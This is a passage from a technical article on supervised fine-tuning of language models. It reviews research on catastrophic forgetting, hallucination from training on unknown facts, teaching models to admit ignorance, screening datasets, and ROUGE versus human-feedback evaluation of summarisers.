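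To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, they built a small image task in which the network had to name any even digit for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. The KL divergence from the original model to the tuned one, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The opposite direction, used in the tablet example, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. With language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation, 71%.

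They also worked out which correct labels for the image task were closest to the original network's predictions, and ran SFT on those. That network forgot less than the one trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. So even if this account is right, fixed data can be safe, provided the answers stay close to what the model would have written.

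Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on that test and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With GRPO it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the others. SFT sometimes produced larger gains, but also larger losses. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gained 24.2 points on instruction following with SFT and 17.0 with GRPO, but lost more on other tests with SFT.

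To find the reason, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the RL method one at a time. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, which preference training also uses, made little difference in most cases. With a simpler RL method that doesn't compare answers within a group, the model learned less, but forgetting stayed about as low. That left the on-policy data as the likely cause.

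Lambert relates Chen and colleagues' explanation to where each method gets its samples. SFT draws them from the target answers and spreads the model's probability to cover them all, whereas RL draws them from the model and shifts probability towards the ones that succeed. SFT preserved more old knowledge in a simulation where the model's distribution had a single peak. But when Chen and colleagues gave the model separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task, which they think is closer to a real language model, RL could move the new peak and leave the old one nearly intact.

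The two studies' findings conflict on one point. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself. *RL's Razor* implies that those answers should have kept the model close to where it began, yet it still forgot severely. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained it on the correct ones, it forgot little or nothing and did as well on the new task as it did with ordinary SFT. They say that divergence from the starting model didn't always track forgetting in their experiments. Either the answers have to be regenerated as the model changes, or something else in the SFT runs caused the forgetting.

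### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a reward, but many developers have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which turns those examples into on-policy training. SDFT uses two versions of the same model, a student that is given only the question and a teacher that is also given the example answer in its prompt.

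In the leaflet case, the student might draft "Just take 1 tonight" while the pharmacist's example says "Take one tonight". At each token of the draft, SDFT moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, which is also given the pharmacist's answer. The teacher can give "1" and "one" equal probability and "two" a very low one, which the one-hot target can't do, so the student doesn't have to copy the pharmacist's wording. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

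Shenfeld and colleagues report that models trained with SDFT learned new tasks better than models trained with SFT and forgot much less, and that one model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method relies on the model's ability to use an example in its prompt. If the teacher still favours two tablets with the pharmacist's answer in its prompt, the student learns to favour two tablets as well.

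Later work has qualified the claims. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at every token, which favours learning new abilities over keeping old ones, and proposes a way to limit the teacher's influence. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between SFT and self-distillation in learning a single task. SDFT also takes more compute, about 1.9 times as much as SFT according to Joshi and colleagues, because the student has to write an answer before it can learn from it.

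### Choosing a checkpoint by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues suspected that much of the reported forgetting came from how the SFT runs had been set up. They repeated several experiments from the SDFT paper and from Chen and colleagues, changing only the learning rate and batch size. In the tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B had to choose the right software tool and fill in its inputs. The highest-scoring run reached 67.35%. A run with a fifth of the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size scored 1.03 points lower, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's average score on six older abilities.

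Those 1.03 points amount to one question, because the tool-use test has only 97. The high-scoring setting reduced some old abilities much more than the average shows, taking instruction following from 73.3% to 40.1% and code generation from 64.0% to 47.4%. SDFT matched the best tool-use score and kept slightly more of the old abilities than the gentler SFT run, averaging 64.4 against 63.5.

The effect was even larger in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on the old ones, in percentage points. The first SFT column uses settings that reproduce the reported forgetting.

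| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and batch size | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

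Most of the forgetting goes away in every row, although the training answers are as off-policy as before. This suggests that off-policy data was not the main cause in these cases. GRPO still does better on general knowledge with the 1-billion-parameter model, and it teaches the 8-billion-parameter model more instruction following with a similar loss of other abilities. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO with essentially one set of settings, so it might improve if it were tuned as carefully.

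Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues used the starting model's own answers in that test, while Joshi and colleagues used smaller batches and answers from a larger model.

A developer therefore needs a rule for choosing among the checkpoints that different settings produce. Joshi and colleagues add the gain on the new task to the average change on the old abilities and pick the checkpoint with the highest sum. On the chemistry questions, the SFT checkpoint with the best new-task score gained 36.8 points and lost 8.5, for a sum of 28.3. The checkpoint that the rule chose gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, for a sum of 33.2. Where some losses are unacceptable, they suggest setting a limit on forgetting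 and picking the checkpoint with the largest gain within it.

With the first rule, SFT did about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but worse on questions from the American bar exam, where SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When forgetting was limited to three points, SFT's best gain on the exam was 7.3 and SDFT's was 18.5. SDFT therefore seems most useful when a task requires larger changes to the model. It also kept more of the old abilities across a wider range of learning rates, which helps developers who can do only a few runs. But SDFT still needed the rule, because some of its best-scoring checkpoints had forgotten several points more for almost no extra gain.

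The sum can hide a serious loss in one ability. The chosen chemistry checkpoint lost 1.4 points on average, but its instruction-following score fell by nine points while its code score rose by almost six. For the leaflet assistant, that loss could matter more than any gain in code. A developer would do better to average only the abilities the assistant needs, or to set separate limits for the important ones.

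Testing nine abilities for every run takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues used chemistry as a trial task to choose a smaller set of three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Using these three tests led to the same choice of checkpoints as the full set on the other two tasks. They also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate whenever the old abilities fall by more than two points. The search needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best SFT checkpoint for chemistry and tool use, but its checkpoint for the bar exam scored 2.7 points below the best one.

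The evidence has some weaknesses. The tool-use test was too small to split into separate sets, so Joshi and colleagues used the same 97 questions to choose checkpoints and to report results. Many of the bar-exam questions are reworded versions of questions in the training data. They had trouble reproducing the full amount of forgetting reported in the SDFT paper and don't know why. They trained models no larger than 14 billion parameters, didn't test LoRA, and don't explain why a high learning rate harms old abilities so much more than the new one.

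Joshi and colleagues also didn't repeat the broad comparison in *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings of both supervised fine-tuning and RL and still found that RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Careless tuning can't easily explain that result, unless Shenfeld and colleagues' search missed the gentle settings that worked for Joshi and colleagues.

Another approach keeps the fixed dataset and limits the drift directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, first tune a model in the ordinary way, then return to the original and move it towards the tuned one in small stages. At each stage the target is a blend of the current model's probabilities and the tuned model's. They report that ordinary SFT lost more than 53% of the old performance on two tasks, school mathematics and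 medical calculation, while their method lost less than 5% with nearly the same gains. But they also prove that a model that matched every target exactly would end up identical to the ordinary tuned one, with the same forgetting. The benefit must therefore come from stopping before that point or from matching the targets imperfectly. The loss from ordinary SFT is also so large that a lower learning rate might have prevented most of it.

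## Matching the training answers to what the model knows

A correct example answer can still teach the model something bad. Suppose the leaflet assistant's training set includes a question about how long an opened bottle of a rare cough syrup keeps. The prompt contains no leaflet, and the pharmacist's answer is "Six weeks". SFT raises the probability of "Six weeks" even if the pretraining text never mentioned this syrup. In that case, the model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to give exact figures for medicines it has no information about.

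### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained this worry in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. He described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training text, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. If the graph includes the genre of *Star Wars*, a training pair with the answer "Sci-Fi" just teaches the model to output facts it already has. If the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a pair with the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer without knowing, which leads it to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Training on wrong answers can instead teach the model to withhold facts it has.

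SFT doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the people who write the pairs usually can't either, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when a stronger model writes the answers, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more. He thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt, but that reinforcement learning would be needed to teach it when to express it.

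### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To test this argument, researchers need to find out what a model knows before they tune it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave each question to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by taking the most probable token at every step and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They then sorted the questions by how many of each question's 170 answers were right.

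| Category | Definition | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but a random draw sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
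| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A model might store a fact but fail to produce it in 170 attempts, though this seems to be rare. After tuning on other facts, the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown pairs. They scored the tuned models on separate questions, which a model could answer only from its pretraining. The models learned the known pairs first. At the best checkpoint, after five to ten epochs, they had learned few of the Unknown pairs, and removing those pairs from the data made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the models memorised them. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

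accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and Unknown pairs the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In that setting, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

The damage also spread to seven kinds of question that never appeared in training. The formula had the same form for these questions, with smaller effects of 3.2 for known pairs and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning unfamiliar answers to "Where is X located?" could therefore make the model worse at "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned the habit Schulman described, of answering without knowledge.

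In experiments that trained on one category at a time, MaybeKnown pairs gave better results than any other category, including the facts the model knew most securely. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Trained only on | All test questions, best checkpoint | All test questions, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
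| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown pairs mainly improved the model's answers to other MaybeKnown questions, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. The bottom row is worrying because, after long training on Unknown facts alone, the model failed on nearly half the questions it had reliably answered before. The study used a single model and short factual answers, so the exact figures may not apply to a chat assistant.

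### When new facts damage old ones

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argued for a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. An invented answer about the cough syrup wouldn't count, since the model never knew how long the syrup keeps. Their results are therefore about lost facts, a special case of the forgetting that SFT can cause.

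They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. They measured the damage on other HighlyKnown facts kept out of training. Within one or two epochs the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable, so the fall came from learning those facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

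They then tried several ways to prevent it. A language model's attention layers move information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token separately. A developer can freeze one kind of layer and train the other. The figures below are final accuracies in percent.

| Training method | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
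| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, known facts only | not trained | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts, but almost none of the new facts. This suits a developer who wants a new style of answer and no new knowledge, but it may not work on every model. Kaplan and colleagues report that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting in the larger models they tried, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and that they had to restrict training to a single weight matrix in each block.

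Self-distillation preserved the old facts while the model learned new ones. In this version, the developer trains for one epoch on known facts, then freezes a copy of the model as the teacher. Training continues on the full mixture with an added penalty:

loss = next-token loss + *λ* × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The penalty is the KL divergence between teacher and student, weighted by *λ*, which they set to 1. Unlike the SDFT teacher, this one never gets an example answer as extra help, and the student doesn't write its own drafts. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak. The larger models also kept about 95% of their held-out facts with self-distillation, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary SFT.

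Training only on HighlyKnown facts lowered the model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to between 4% and 5%, well below its level after training on the full mixture. This drop, like the success of MaybeKnown pairs, is a reason not to limit the data to easy questions.

Real training data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They used a larger model to find the facts in the data and write questions about them, then tested on 229 held-out questions that the untuned model answered well. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on these rose from about 82% to 86.9% after three epochs, then dropped to 79.5% after five. Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. After four epochs, a judge model chose the SFT model's answers over the reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared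 with 52.3% for self-distillation, 47.2% for attention-only training and 38.8% for the base model.

These results are encouraging but modest. Ordinary SFT lost the equivalent of only about six questions over the whole of training. The judge's scores vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation probably didn't improve the answers. Stopping SFT after the third epoch would have preserved the facts at least as well as either method, although chat quality peaked a little later.

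### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the lost facts. The first is Schulman's, that SFT teaches the model a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, in which case any unknown facts should do similar damage. The second is limited capacity, where new facts push out old ones as the model fills up, so the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. The third is interference, where learning a new fact disturbs facts about things the model represents similarly.

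To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half the experiments used realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after training on a million with random identifiers.

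The damage also increased gradually with similarity to real cities. At 10,000 facts, the drop was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 for name-like places with two tokens replaced by random ones, 7.2 for those with one token replaced, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. Before any tuning, the base model's internal representations of the four groups had the same order of similarity to real cities.

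Their theory treats the model's memory as a matrix that turns a vector for each place, called its key, into a score for each country. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" then changes Milan's score for Greece by

change = *η* × *a* × *ρ*

where *η* is the learning rate, *a* is how strongly the step pushes the answer towards Greece, and *ρ* is the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. Suppose *η* × *a* is 0.1 and Milan's score for Italy is 2 points above its score for Greece. With an overlap of 0.7, 29 such steps would be enough to make the model place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.07 it would take 286. In practice the new facts name many different countries, so their effects partly cancel, and the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of facts.

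The measured similarities don't fit this theory very well. Even the random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for name-like places. If the overlaps had those values, a million random identifiers should cause more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less than half as much. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, and for this comparison it does so only if the overlaps are much smaller than the similarities they measured.

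The experiment is still strong evidence against the habit explanation for lost facts, because the model kept nearly all its old answers after being trained to answer a million questions without prior knowledge. The model may have learned the habit only for strange-looking names, which would also explain the gradual increase. Self-distillation makes that less likely, because it trained the model to answer the name-like questions too and still prevented most of the loss.

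But Kaplan and colleagues didn't test the model on questions it had never known the answers to, which was the danger in Schulman's Han Solo example. Their invented facts were also all about which country a place is in, so their results don't directly explain why Gekhman's team saw harm spread from one kind of question to another.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that Schulman was largely right about questions outside the model's knowledge. They reasoned that a model can't easily connect an unfamiliar training question to its answer, but can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. It would then give that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

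They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For familiar questions the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but for unfamiliar ones they were always B or C. On new questions, the tuned model favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar. As the subject became less familiar, it moved towards an even split between B and C, a way of guessing it had learned from the unfamiliar examples.

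Developers can use the same effect to teach a model not to guess. To find which general-knowledge questions were unfamiliar to the base model, Kang and colleagues asked it each question 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They then replaced the training answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The tuned model still answered most familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" on unfamiliar ones. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model's refusals were unrelated to how familiar the question was. A developer who adds a few hundred "I don't know" answers without checking what the model knows will probably get the same result.

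*R-Tuning*, an earlier method by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), keeps the correct answer in the training text and adds a statement of confidence. The base model first answers each training question once. The training text contains the question and the correct answer, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" if the base model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In use, the system can hide answers that the model follows with "I am unsure". R-Tuning still trains the model on unknown facts, so it could cause the interference that Kaplan's team found, though Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch.

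They also tried a version that doesn't compare the model's answers with the right ones. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as unsure. This often worked slightly better, but it could fail badly with medicine leaflets. If a manufacturer has changed a dose and the model consistently gives the old one, this version would attach "I am sure" to the new dose, which the model doesn't know.

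Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is best. On subjects absent from a multiple-choice training set, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary tuning. On one of the tests, though, LLaMA 7B scored lower with R-Tuning than with ordinary tuning, at 74.6 against 78.1. Models with R-Tuning also refused 87% to 99% of questions that had no answer because they contradicted common sense or mentioned invented things. Models with ordinary tuning refused at most 35%.

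A model that refused every question would do even better on unanswerable ones. Zhang and colleagues also calculated accuracy only over the questions a model answered, so needless refusals didn't lower it. The effect of these refusals can be estimated from results by Gekhman and colleagues. They relabelled the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know", and reported how many test questions the model then answered and how many of those answers were right. Their figures for the best checkpoint give the following percentages of all test questions.

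| Labels on the Unknown half | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Relabelling removed more than half the wrong answers, and the accuracy of the remaining answers stayed at 61.8% even after 50 epochs. But the model gave 6.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions. If its other answers didn't change, about one refusal in six was for a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. That is a good trade-off for advice on doses, where a wrong answer can harm someone, but perhaps not for a quiz.

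A model shouldn't refuse to give a long answer entirely when it may know some of the details. For long answers, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model that added 2 points for each true statement and subtracted 3 for each false one. This worked best when they trained the reward model on text from the same base model, whose writing about unfamiliar subjects was mostly wrong and so mostly scored low. In film and book plots, 80% of the tuned model's statements were then true, compared with 45% after SFT and 54% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing. The tuned model gave shorter, vaguer answers on obscure subjects but didn't state fewer true facts overall.

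*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that search for documents, and also a method that puts retrieved passages in the training prompts. The second method chooses between a correct answer and a refusal according to what the model can answer with retrieval. This is the right thing to measure for the leaflet assistant, because a model that can't recall how long the cough syrup keeps should still answer if the leaflet is in its prompt.

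### Screening a dataset

A developer can combine these methods to check a set of question-answer pairs before training.

1. Find the facts in each answer that the prompt doesn't supply. A language model can flag them and write a short question about each, as Kaplan's team did with Alpaca, but a person should check a sample. An answer that only repeats the leaflet needs no further screening.

2. Ask the base model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If the finished system will use retrieval, include the retrieved passages. Gekhman's full procedure would take 340,000 short answers for 2,000 facts. Fewer prompts are cheaper, but wrongly label more facts as Unknown.

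3. Sort the facts by how often the model is right, and keep a mixture of HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown ones. Look separately at questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, since these may reveal outdated information or a mistake in the training pair.

4. For each Unknown fact, add the source to the prompt, remove the pair, or change the answer to an admission of ignorance that tells the user where to look. If the model really has to memorise the fact, self-distillation is safer than ordinary SFT.

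5. Keep some known and unknown questions out of training. After each epoch, count right answers, wrong answers and refusals in each group. Falling accuracy on the known questions is a reason to stop early, and rising refusals on them mean that the model has learned to refuse too often.

6. Repeat the screening whenever the base model changes, because a fact that one model lacks may be familiar to the next.

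## Fine-tuning on summaries and scoring them against human references

Summaries avoid part of this problem, because the document in the prompt should supply every fact the model needs. Developers train a summariser with SFT much as they train a question answerer, but on documents paired with reference summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave their models the forum, title and text of a Reddit post, followed by "TL;DR:". Reddit users put this label, short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary of their own post, and the models learned to continue with the poster's summary. The researchers trained the models for a single pass through the data in batches of 128, using the best of at least seven learning rates they tried.

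The reference summaries still need checking against their source documents. If a pharmacist's summary of a leaflet says that an opened bottle keeps for six weeks, but the leaflet doesn't say this, SFT on that summary teaches the model to add details that the document lacks.

After training, a developer can compare the model's summaries with human references for documents kept out of training. A program can count the words the two summaries share, or people can read both and choose the better one.

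### Counting shared words with ROUGE

The usual word count is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In the basic version, the score is the share of the reference's words or pairs that also appear in the summary:

ROUGE-*n* = matching *n*-word sequences ÷ all *n*-word sequences in the reference

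Suppose the reference is "the council rejected the plan". It has five words and four pairs: "the council", "council rejected", "rejected the" and "the plan".

| Summary | Matching words | ROUGE-1 | Matching pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council approved the plan | the, council, the, plan | 4/5 = 0.8 | the council, the plan | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| councillors voted the proposal down | the | 1/5 = 0.2 | none | 0/4 = 0 |

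The first summary is false and the second is true, but the false one scores much higher on both measures. Ignoring very common words such as "the" doesn't help, since the single-word scores become 0.67 and 0. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, gives 0.8 and 0.2 again.

A second reference would help. If another person had written "councillors voted the plan down", the true summary would match four of its five words and the false one only two. But most large summary datasets have only one reference per document.

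Length also affects the score. A model that copied out the whole document would match nearly every word of the reference, so researchers often report an F-score instead. This combines recall (*R*), the share calculated above, with precision (*P*), the share of the summary's own words that match. The F-score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the council example all three sentences have five words, so recall, precision and F-score are equal.

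### How well ROUGE tracks human judgement

ROUGE has been more useful for comparing summarisation systems than for comparing single summaries. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, cite earlier work in which ROUGE scores averaged over many documents ranked systems reliably. They wanted to know whether ROUGE could also identify the best of several summaries of the same article. Researchers had been using it that way, as a reward in reinforcement learning.

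The study used 500 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories. Each article had five summaries, four from models and one human reference, and five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1. Across the 2,500 summaries, ROUGE-1 scores had a rank correlation of 0.290 with the average ratings, and ROUGE-2 scores had one of 0.259, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

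Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this definition, and ROUGE-1 missed 57% of those that did. They also tried ten other automatic measures, including two that use vectors to compare the meanings of texts. None had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the human ratings, and more than half of the summaries that each measure identified as good did not meet the definition.

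Poor references may explain part of this. The 2,500 summaries included the references themselves, which match themselves perfectly however badly people rated them.

The team then used a reward learned from human ratings to train a system that selects sentences from an article. Five people used a scale of 1 to 3 to rate summaries of 30 articles by this system and two earlier ones. The ROUGE scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, come from all 11,490 test articles.

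| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL, sentence selection only | 41.5 | 18.7 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 18.2 | 2.27 |
| System trained on the learned reward | 39.6 | 18.1 | 2.52 |

People ranked the systems in the exact reverse of ROUGE's order, so averaging ROUGE over many documents doesn't always make it reliable. Böhm and colleagues attribute the first system's high ROUGE scores to its longer summaries, which averaged 94.5 tokens, compared with 83.4 for Refresh and 85.6 for their own system. Four of the first system's 30 summaries also repeated sentences, which people disliked.

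In another comparison, they trained the same system, this time with rephrasing, on either ROUGE or the learned reward. The version trained on ROUGE scored higher on ROUGE, but three people rated the version trained on the learned reward higher for 15 of 20 articles. Some errors resembled the council example. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout, but a summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

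### Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit experiment

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a summariser could improve considerably when it was trained on people's choices between summaries instead of on word overlap with human references. OpenAI later used the same method to train InstructGPT.

They started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept only those from forums that a general reader could understand. They removed comments, follow-up posts, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts on certain topics such as suicide, and nearly 20,000 exact duplicates. They then dropped posts whose summaries contained a lot of profanity, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly so that length would have less influence on people's choices. This left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. They kept about 5% of these posts out of training.

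The team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3-like models of up to 13 billion parameters on the posters' summaries. They then trained the 1.3-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter models further, using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.

Instead of relying on ROUGE, the researchers tested the models by showing people a post with two summaries, one from a model and one from the poster. People preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model 61% of the time. The supervised model ten times its size won only 43% of its comparisons. A model whose summaries were as good as the posters' would win half the time, so supervised fine-tuning alone had produced summaries slightly worse than those it imitated.

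The feedback models had also learned to write longer summaries, which can include more of the post. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. In simplified form, it says

log-odds of choosing A over B = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *c* × ln(length of A ÷ length of B)

where *s* is a score for whoever wrote the summary and *c* is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons with summaries 20% longer than the references, and *c* is 1. The corrected win rate would then be 66%.

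In the real data, correcting for length lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the difference between the feedback model and the supervised one. The feedback model also did better when the team compared summaries of similar length.

Next, people scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

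- coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary included;
- accuracy, or whether the post supported what the summary said;
- coherence, or how easy the summary was to read on its own;
- overall quality.

The feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four measures, with the largest improvement in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries.

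The team also tested the Reddit models on CNN/DailyMail articles without training them on news. The table gives average summary length in characters and average overall quality on the same seven-point scale.

| Source of the news summary | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, SFT and feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on news references | 300 | 5.40 |
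| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, SFT on news references | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training on feedback about Reddit posts clearly improved the news summaries. The feedback model came within 0.15 points of a same-sized model trained on news, and its summaries were little more than half as long.

The experiment gave further evidence against ROUGE. When people compared two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, ROUGE matched their choice 56.9% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that always picked the longer one. For pairs by the feedback model, it matched their choice 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Those pairs were harder to judge, since two people agreed on them only about 60% of the time, but the reward model still matched people's choices in 62.3% of cases. On news, however, ROUGE did correctly rank the feedback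 models above the ones tuned only on Reddit summaries.

### When the reference is weak

A win rate of 61% over human summaries is less impressive than it sounds because the human summaries were written by Reddit posters, amateurs who usually wrote a line or two for readers who could see the whole post. The people comparing the summaries instead judged how well each one conveyed the post to somebody who couldn't read it.

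In one example, a 20-year-old man asked for tips before a date at the beach. He had been in a relationship for three years but had never gone on a date. His own summary described a first date after three years in a relationship, so a reader could think he had dated before. The feedback model wrote that it was his first ever date and added that they would be cycling there.

The news references had different faults. People rated the first three sentences of an article higher than the human reference, partly because they were longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that at equal length, the opening sentences would score 5.68 for quality and the references 5.54. In 20 of the 143 comparisons they examined, people had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of these 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline.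 In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights that news sites print beside a story, which researchers had reused as summaries.

Such references distort both training and evaluation. SFT trains the model to leave out key points and add unsupported ones. When its summaries are later compared with the references, the model scores well either for repeating these faults or for beating a poor standard. T5 scored higher than the references it had learned from, although it copied heavily. About 69% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 37% for the references.

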